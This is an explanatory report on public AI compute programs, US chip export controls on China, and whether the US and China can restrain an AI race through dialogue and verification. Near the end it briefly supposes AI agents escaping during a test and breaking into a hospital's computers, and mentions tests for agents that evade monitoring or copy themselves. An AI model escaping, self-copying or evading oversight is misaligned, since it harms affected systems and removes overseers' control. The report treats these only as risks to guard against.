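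The EU now wants much larger "gigafactories", for which governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Companies would build and run the sites, and public bodies would buy computing time from them. In November 2026, the organizers postponed the deadline for bids, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates in December and February.

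### Idle chips in India

India's compute program shows why buying capacity is easier than getting people to use it. The government does not own most of the chips in the program. It asks cloud companies to bid low hourly prices, approves users and, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), pays up to 40% of their bills. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers each cited at least five times) or an equivalent citation record. The program automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours once a month, but a committee reviews larger ones.

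PIB, the Indian government's press office, advertises more than 38,000 "high-end" GPUs at ₹65 an hour. The analysis site veda.ng compared that price with the winning bids from May 2025 and found that it matched the price of basic chips. An Nvidia H100, suitable for training large models, cost ₹153 an hour on demand, and the newer B200 cost ₹323.

TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reports that only a fifth of the IndiaAI program's GPUs were in use in March 2026, and attributes this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. According to press reports cited by veda.ng, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the program had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. More than half of the unused GPUs had therefore not yet been assigned to users.

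In August, a minister told parliament that the program had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running continuously, 38,000 GPUs could supply that many hours in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the largest awards, since the start-up Sarvam AI alone reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

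Users also want different things from the program. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) quotes a consultant who says that over 60% of start-ups asking for access want to run existing models for their customers. These start-ups need a steady supply of compute at a predictable price, but some leases last only seven days. Researchers training large models complain that many of the available chips are better suited to running models.

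India has responded by taking on more of the financial risk. In its latest round, it plans to add 10,000 GPUs and buy five years of their time in advance. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the average price in earlier rounds at about ₹115 an hour. At that price, the five years would cost about ₹50 billion, almost half of the mission's budget. If users needed the GPUs only a fifth of the time, each hour of use would cost the government ₹575. The government also plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity to foreign customers, which would reduce waste but weaken the claim that the chips are for India.

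### How far public machines are from the frontier

Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful for AI as an H100. When it began full service in July 2025, the world's largest AI data center had 55 times its computing power, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, according to estimates from Epoch AI. The largest data center's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the largest site had about 300 times Isambard-AI's capacity by November 2026.

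The largest AI data centers need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Britain plans to make AIRR 20 times as large by 2030. At the current rate, the record for a single private site grows 20-fold in about two and a half years, so AIRR would still fall further behind. AIRR's number of chips did not change between July 2025 and April 2026, a minister told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). Meanwhile, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers. The EU faces a similar problem. It originally wanted about 100,000 advanced chips in each gigafactory, which the largest private site had by September 2024. Newer chips will each do more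 work, but construction will not begin until 2027.

Public programs can't realistically give universities a computer as powerful as a frontier developer's, but they can pay for studies of existing models, smaller models for neglected languages, and scientific work that doesn't need the largest AI models.

### What national totals leave out

The OECD's policy databases cover compute as well as data. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), the British entry, lists the machines, the budget and the limits on each type of award. In 2023, the OECD published advice on planning national compute, and it has since worked on a way to measure how much AI computing the big cloud companies offer in each country. A government can learn from such comparisons that it has far fewer chips than its neighbors, but not necessarily whether it needs more.

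Counting chips as if they were all equal is misleading. One B200 does more than twice as much AI work as an H100, which does several times as much as a basic chip. Converting everything into "H100 equivalents" helps, but the right conversion depends on the task. Training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips, so 5,000 chips in one building are more useful for training than 500 in each of ten cities.

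Totals also leave out how often people use the chips and who controls them. A data center in Britain adds to British capacity even if an American company owns it and rents it to customers in Asia. Frontier data centers can also have different owners and users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. A government that wants to keep a hospital's AI running in a crisis needs to know who could switch off the machines, who supplies spare parts and whose laws those companies must obey.

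Outsiders can check some claims about compute without a government's help. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its tracker covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimates also change quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the Colossus 2 site in Memphis at 946 megawatts, but another of its pages gives 1,246. Governments could help by publishing how many chips of each type are in every public program, how many hours people used them and who owns them.

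### Shared machines and bilateral deals

Europe has gone furthest in sharing compute. Eleven countries and the EU paid for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. EuroHPC JU allocated half of LUMI's time to users across Europe, and the eleven countries divided the rest according to what each had paid. This let small countries use a machine that none of them would have bought alone. The UK joined EuroHPC JU in 2024, and its government promised in its roadmap to work with like-minded countries to widen access further.

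Global promises to share compute are weaker. Governments at India's AI Impact Summit backed a charter on spreading access to AI resources, but it doesn't require anyone to give away computing time.

Bilateral deals involve far more chips, usually on terms that suit the supplier. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, almost five times the capacity of New Carlisle in November 2026. The Emirates agreed to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to invest in the United States. The deal gives the Emirates access to the best chips, but also gives Washington influence over how they use them.

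### How US chip controls work

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required companies to get a license before selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and it usually denies the license. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Other rules restrict the memory chips that AI systems need and the machines for making advanced chips.

The department identifies powerful chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate it, officials multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. They do this for each type of calculation the chip can do and use the highest result. An Nvidia H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a license, as do some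 weaker chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Rule for China as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | License required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Officials consider each application |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Officials normally refuse |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limit. The chip is slow at the calculations used in training, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models, so officials added a separate restriction in 2025. The department has had to revise the rules repeatedly because manufacturers have a reason to improve whatever a limit doesn't measure.

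The main changes in 2025 and early 2026 moved in both directions:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued a rule that would cap chip sales to most countries |
| April 2025 | Required licenses for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Dropped the worldwide caps before they took effect |
| August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| September 2025 | Extended trade restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms at least half own |
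| November 2025 | Suspended the September rule for a year after a deal with China |
| January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of H200-class chips to China |

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip can qualify for export to China only if its total processing performance (TPP), the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A seller can ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it sells in the United States, and a US laboratory must test the chips first. The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips' value. Supporters of the change want Chinese companies to keep depending on American chips. Critics object that the H200, which meets the rule's technical limits, has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

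Members of Congress from both parties have tried to limit the president's freedom to relax the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would help expose smuggling by requiring exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. In January 2026, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to companies that rent out restricted chips over the internet. Each bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

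### Whether the controls slow China or speed its self-reliance

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of AI chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that bans on chip exports to China were a bigger problem for the company than money. In June 2025, a senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. Smuggling is also a sign that buyers can't get enough chips legally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

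Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026. Chinese developers may have kept up by using efficient methods, stockpiling or renting chips, and copying from American models. They might have done better with more chips, so the small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. A chip shortage may also affect how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve more than it affects its best model's test scores.

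Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang has an obvious interest in lifting the restrictions, but the Chinese government's actions support his argument. After Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced working chips.

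China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of 2022. It set up a large national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made the industry a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips, even though those chips were worse than Nvidia's.

Export controls can both cut China's chip imports and speed up the growth of its own production, and which effect is larger depends on how many years one looks ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China makes 200,000 chips a year. Without controls, it could also import a million a year, and its own production would grow by 25% a year. With controls, it would import none, but its production would grow by 60% a year.

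| Year | Chips obtained that year, without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 million | 0.20 million |
| 3 | 1.31 million | 0.51 million |
| 5 | 1.49 million | 1.31 million |
| 6 | 1.61 million | 2.10 million |
| 8 | 1.95 million | 5.37 million |

In this example, the controls reduce China's yearly supply of chips for five years and then increase it. China's total stock of chips doesn't catch up with what it would have been without controls until the eighth year. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2028 therefore has good reason to support the controls, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has reason to worry about them. If production grew by only 40% a year with controls, even the yearly supply would not catch up until the eighth year.

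US export controls have probably slowed China's AI development so far. Allowing China to buy large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips would reduce that effect, but China would still have a reason to become self-reliant because the US has shown that it may change the rules again.

### When competition over compute does harm

Some of the waste comes from countries separately buying chips they could share. Suppose six countries each need 10,000 chips for two months of training a year. If each buys its own, they pay for 60,000 chips that sit idle ten months a year, when 10,000 would be enough if they took turns. Countries may reasonably pay extra for chips they control in an emergency, but they need that control more for hospitals and defense than for most research.

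Governments also lose money by bidding against one another for private data centers. If two equally suitable regions would gain the same amount from a data center, each has reason to keep raising its offer until the company gets nearly all of that gain, even though the company would have built in one of them anyway. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other US state, a sales-tax exemption saved their owners $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Some of the owners' investment might have gone elsewhere without the exemption, so the full amount wasn't necessarily wasted. The EU's plan to pay gigafactories for computing time carries less risk of this kind of waste, provided that people use the time.

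Pressure to build quickly can also weaken environmental and planning rules. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to find ways to exempt data centers from environmental reviews. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus for about a year before local officials granted a permit for 15 of them, and nearby residents complained about the pollution. Removing pointless delays does no harm, but faster approval is harmful when people exposed to the pollution lose their chance to object, especially if the only reason for hurrying is that another region might get the investment.

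Buying from several companies doesn't fully end a government's dependence on others. Britain's public AI machines use Nvidia, Intel and AMD chips, which gives it some protection if one company raises its prices. After the EU–US trade deal, the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. But these companies are all American, and the worldwide caps that Washington issued in January 2025 would have limited many friendly countries, including India and Poland, to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The caps never took effect, but they showed that even "sovereign" machines can depend on another government's permission.

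Controls can also provoke retaliation that affects industries well outside AI. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for electronics and weapons. After the September 2025 rule, China announced controls on foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, metals used in cars, wind turbines and missiles. Both governments suspended their latest measures a few weeks later. Car makers in Europe and Japan, which had no part in the dispute, had to prepare for shortages.

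### What wider access makes possible

The best case for public compute is that independent researchers need chips to check what developers say about their models, which is true whether or not a country is trying to beat its rivals. A very large open-weight model may need eight chips to run, so even AIRR's entry-level award would cover about seven weeks of continuous testing. Britain has given its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, priority access to public compute, and NAIRR's goals include research on AI security and on how models work internally.

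Wider access carries some risk, because a person could use public chips to remove a model's safeguards. Programs can reduce that risk by reviewing projects and recording who uses each machine, though the reviews shouldn't be as slow as India's. Someone with bad intentions could also rent chips commercially without a project review.

Most public compute programs still serve only their own country. Projects using Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. This rule makes sense to taxpayers, but it leaves out researchers in countries that can't afford a program. Reserving 5% of the capacity of Isambard-AI, an AIRR supercomputer, for those researchers would provide about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for nearly 240 entry-level projects.

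## Whether the United States and China can restrain each other

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a lasting limit on frontier AI would need both governments to enforce it. Writers disagree about whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would exploit the other's restraint, or an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

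### The argument that restraint would fail

Aschenbrenner thought an international safety treaty was "fanciful". He argued that governments would take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only when they understood how powerful it was, and that by then they would also believe a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. In his view, each side could break a treaty quickly and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this reasoning and disputes it.

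The post also quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if a rival attacks. Ash argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have no way to respond once its rival succeeded. He thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

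### The argument that both would prefer restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, a country would have good reason to attack a rival's project before the rival could finish it. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't see the project, or thought they might still win. But the assumptions rule out rivals who don't understand the stakes, such a large project is unlikely to stay hidden, and if rivals could still win, the leader might lose.

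Losing control of an AI system would also be more dangerous on these assumptions, because a system able to defeat a great power's military could threaten the country that built it. The rapid growth in abilities that made the system decisive would make it harder to control. Whoever ran it could gain enough power to end democracy at home.

This argument is aimed at people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. An official who only wants American companies to sell more AI than Chinese ones can reject it without contradiction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

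### How the assumptions decide the game

The LessWrong post uses a simple model to show when a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Winning safely is worth W, a disaster costs both countries D, and the winner has a probability p of losing control of its AI. If neither country builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A country that builds it alone expects

(1 − p)W − pD.

This is positive when p is below W/(W + D), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above that cutoff, it is an assurance game. The cutoff is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks a disaster would be no worse than winning would be good.

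The harm from losing to the rival, X, doesn't affect the cutoff. It does affect how much trust a country needs. If the two countries are equally likely to win when both race, and c is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

c(pD − (1 − p)W) > (1 − c)(1 − p)(W + X)/2.

With W at 100 and D at 900, a country would need at least this much confidence in its rival's restraint:

| Chance of losing control | If losing costs 100 | If losing costs 300 |
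|---|---|---|
| 5% | Restraint is never better | Restraint is never better |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

Someone who fears Chinese domination and someone who doesn't could therefore agree that this is an assurance game but disagree about whether to trust China. Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a claim about c. Better verification could change his mind, while better evidence of danger would raise p. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI could too, restraint might be the better choice whatever the rival did.

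### When one country is ahead

The United States and China are not equally advanced, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* accounts for this gap. In the model, each country either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how certain the countries are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

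| Stable result | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe so much that racing isn't worthwhile |
| Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it trusted the other to do so |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the follower sees a small chance to overtake it |
| Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

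American officials worry most about the third result, in which China would use an American pause to catch up. A larger lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but doesn't necessarily persuade the follower to pause too. A race is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level, which is worrying because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind.

The paper finds little room for a moratorium now but expects more room as fear of losing control of AI grows. It cites open letters and opinion polls as evidence of that fear. Leaders' beliefs matter more in its model, and the evidence about those beliefs is mixed. Xi Jinping, China's president, has mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech, according to the LessWrong post. Trump has blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

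### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China held talks in 2026 amid considerable distrust. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, a White House memo accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). By September, officials from both countries were discussing AI alongside trade, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Bessent wanted a hotline and named runaway AI agents as one of the main risks to discuss, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報).

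Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed to. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' September lists |
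| Incidents | A channel for "super intelligence" incidents | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September lists |
| Military use of AI | Humans must always be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI must always stay under human control | No joint text |

The American and Chinese texts from September are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which says the two presidents agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the technology AI throughout. The difference could matter if officials write a binding rule, because a rule about superintelligence might not cover today's AI agents.

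China's list adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts said the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Neither list limits AI development. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Bessent said the channel was still being set up, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

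The Shenzhen meeting produced a broader but less detailed promise. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's Russian-language report mentions only Xi's call for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither side has explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

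Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" without going into what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is hard to tell what he would accept as a guardrail.

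The competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and extended them to overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disputes over chips unresolved. Bessent insisted that competition wouldn't affect the military understanding. That may be true of a promise that requires little of either side, but a limit on training would directly affect who was ahead. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

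### Why China objects to American pacing plans

China has accepted talks with the US government but has criticized the slowdown that American companies proposed. In his first pacing essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world." Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

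The objection is partly about who benefits. If both countries slow down equally while the United States keeps its chip controls, China stays behind. Suppose mutual restraint is worth −20 to China instead of 0 because it makes second place permanent. In the earlier example, China would then prefer to race alone as long as the chance of losing control was below 12%, instead of 10%. A larger disadvantage, such as a permanent military one, could raise the cutoff much more.

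On September 28, a journalist asked Guo whether the new dialogue reflected Washington's narrower approach, which focuses on safety and warnings, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Guo said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. In November, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it, the spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries shouldn't divide along ideological lines or form closed groups, according to China News Service (中国新闻网).

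These statements also serve China's interests, since wider access to AI supply chains would help it catch up. But they suggest that China might consider limits that apply equally to both countries. It would probably resist a plan openly meant to preserve an American lead, and might ask for looser chip controls in return for slowing down.

### What each side could check

Unlike a promise to talk, a limit on training needs inspectors. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Those conditions have helped inspectors enforce earlier agreements, but they look less likely for AI now because research and services for ordinary customers often use the same chips and data centers.

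Governments could combine several methods, each of which would miss something.

| What a country would declare or allow | How the other could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images, permits and power lines | Small or underground sites, and computing rented abroad |
| Number of AI chips | Factory records, serial numbers and random counts | Smuggled chips and old stockpiles |
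| Power use | Electricity meters and heat sensors | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Inspections | Visits to see the chips and records of their work | Undeclared sites and changes between visits |
| Large training runs | Comparing reports with chip and power records, and repeating small parts of the training | Many smaller runs, improvements after the main training, and better algorithms |

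The methods work better together. If a factory reported selling 100,000 chips to a country that had declared only 80,000, inspectors would know to look for the rest. They would also have reason to visit a site that used far more electricity than its declared chips needed. But none of these checks can detect when a researcher discovers a more efficient way to train a model.

As algorithms improve, small secret sites become more dangerous. Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips, each about as powerful as an Nvidia H100. They would need about 14 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 12,000 American homes. At a combined 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, they would take 289 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, two years later the same chips could train an equally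 capable model in 32 days. If the other country had a 10% chance each month of discovering the site, its chance of doing so before the training run finished would fall from about 63% to 10%.

A site that small couldn't keep up in an open race, where the largest data centers have far more chips. It could matter much more under a moratorium, because the models it had to beat would stay the same. Unless the limit on compute kept falling, inspectors would have to get better at finding small sites.

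Access for inspectors is the hardest political problem. Chatham House, a British research institute, says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it can regulate its own companies. It says lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Inspectors might need less access if they checked chips and power records and ran agreed tests without copying the model, but even a list of data centers would help a spy or saboteur.

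The United States and the Soviet Union began with limits they could check from a distance. Their 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. Both countries continued testing underground. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centers might similarly lead developers to train in smaller ones. The agreement could still give inspectors experience and make secret training slower and more expensive.

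*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that while missiles and planes are easy to count, tests of AI capability are imprecise, so the two countries could see the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. An agreement based on chip numbers would avoid some of those disputes, but the countries could still disagree about whether one side's better algorithms had given it an unfair advantage.

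### Threatening to stop a rival's project

Some strategists hope that fear of sabotage could restrain the United States and China even if they don't trust each other. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the proposal discussed in *Against racing to AGI*, each country would expect the other to stop it from finishing a superintelligence project.

The main objection to threatening sabotage is that a mistake could start a war. A government might misjudge what a data center was for, or expect the damage to stay limited while the country under attack believed its survival was at stake. The threat would also give both sides a reason to hide and protect their data centers, which would make inspections harder. Sabotage might delay a particular project, but it is a poor basis for a stable agreement.

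### Steps that need less trust

Smaller agreements could show how each government behaves before either risks its lead.

| Step | Main cost | What keeping the promise would show |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents | Embarrassment and clues about a country's capabilities | Willingness to share bad news |
| Sharing safety research | Some methods might help the rival | Some agreement about the danger |
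| Human control of nuclear weapons | Little, if neither side plans to automate launches | A shared fear of accidental war |
| Required tests before release | Time and revenue | Willingness to delay products |

Incident reporting has the clearest immediate use. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. With a quick warning, American officials could explain what happened and help the hospital stop the agents. The two governments would have to agree in advance which incidents to report, how soon, and who would answer the call. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

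The most informative report would be about an accident that the other country couldn't easily have discovered. A government would have reason not to make such a report, because it could embarrass a leading company and reveal how capable the company's models were. Reporting only incidents already in the news would be much less informative. Even honest reporting wouldn't prove that a country would slow down, but it would make inspectors' declarations more credible later.

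Safety research is easier to share when it helps prevent accidents without making models more capable. In 1962, an American official similarly made nuclear safety measures public, describing the locks that prevented unauthorized use of US weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. The United States and China could start by sharing tests for whether AI agents evade monitoring or copy themselves. If both used the same tests, they would have a common basis for deciding when a model was too dangerous. But sharing tests would not slow either country down, so it would be weak evidence that either would accept a limit.

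In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement on nuclear weapons, affirming that humans should control the decision to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that automated launch decisions might still appeal to a weaker nuclear power that feared falling further behind. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

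Neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command software, so each would mostly have to take the other's word. "Human involvement" can also mean very little. If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about as many as the Maven system helped US planners select in Iran, the officer would have 86 seconds for each. A stronger promise would require the person to have enough time to refuse and some information that didn't come from AI. Keeping humans in control is worthwhile, but neither government gives up much by promising it, so the promise is little evidence that either is ready to slow AI development.

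Required tests before release would reveal more about whether each government will restrain its own companies. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin (财新) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Suppose both countries required 30 days of testing after a developer declared a model finished. Each country could compare the dates when the other's developers declared models finished with the dates when they released them. A government that enforced the wait on its leading company would be giving up revenue for safety. The rule would not cover models that companies used only internally. Extending it to those models would be a harder test of whether either government was ready to accept limits on development itself.
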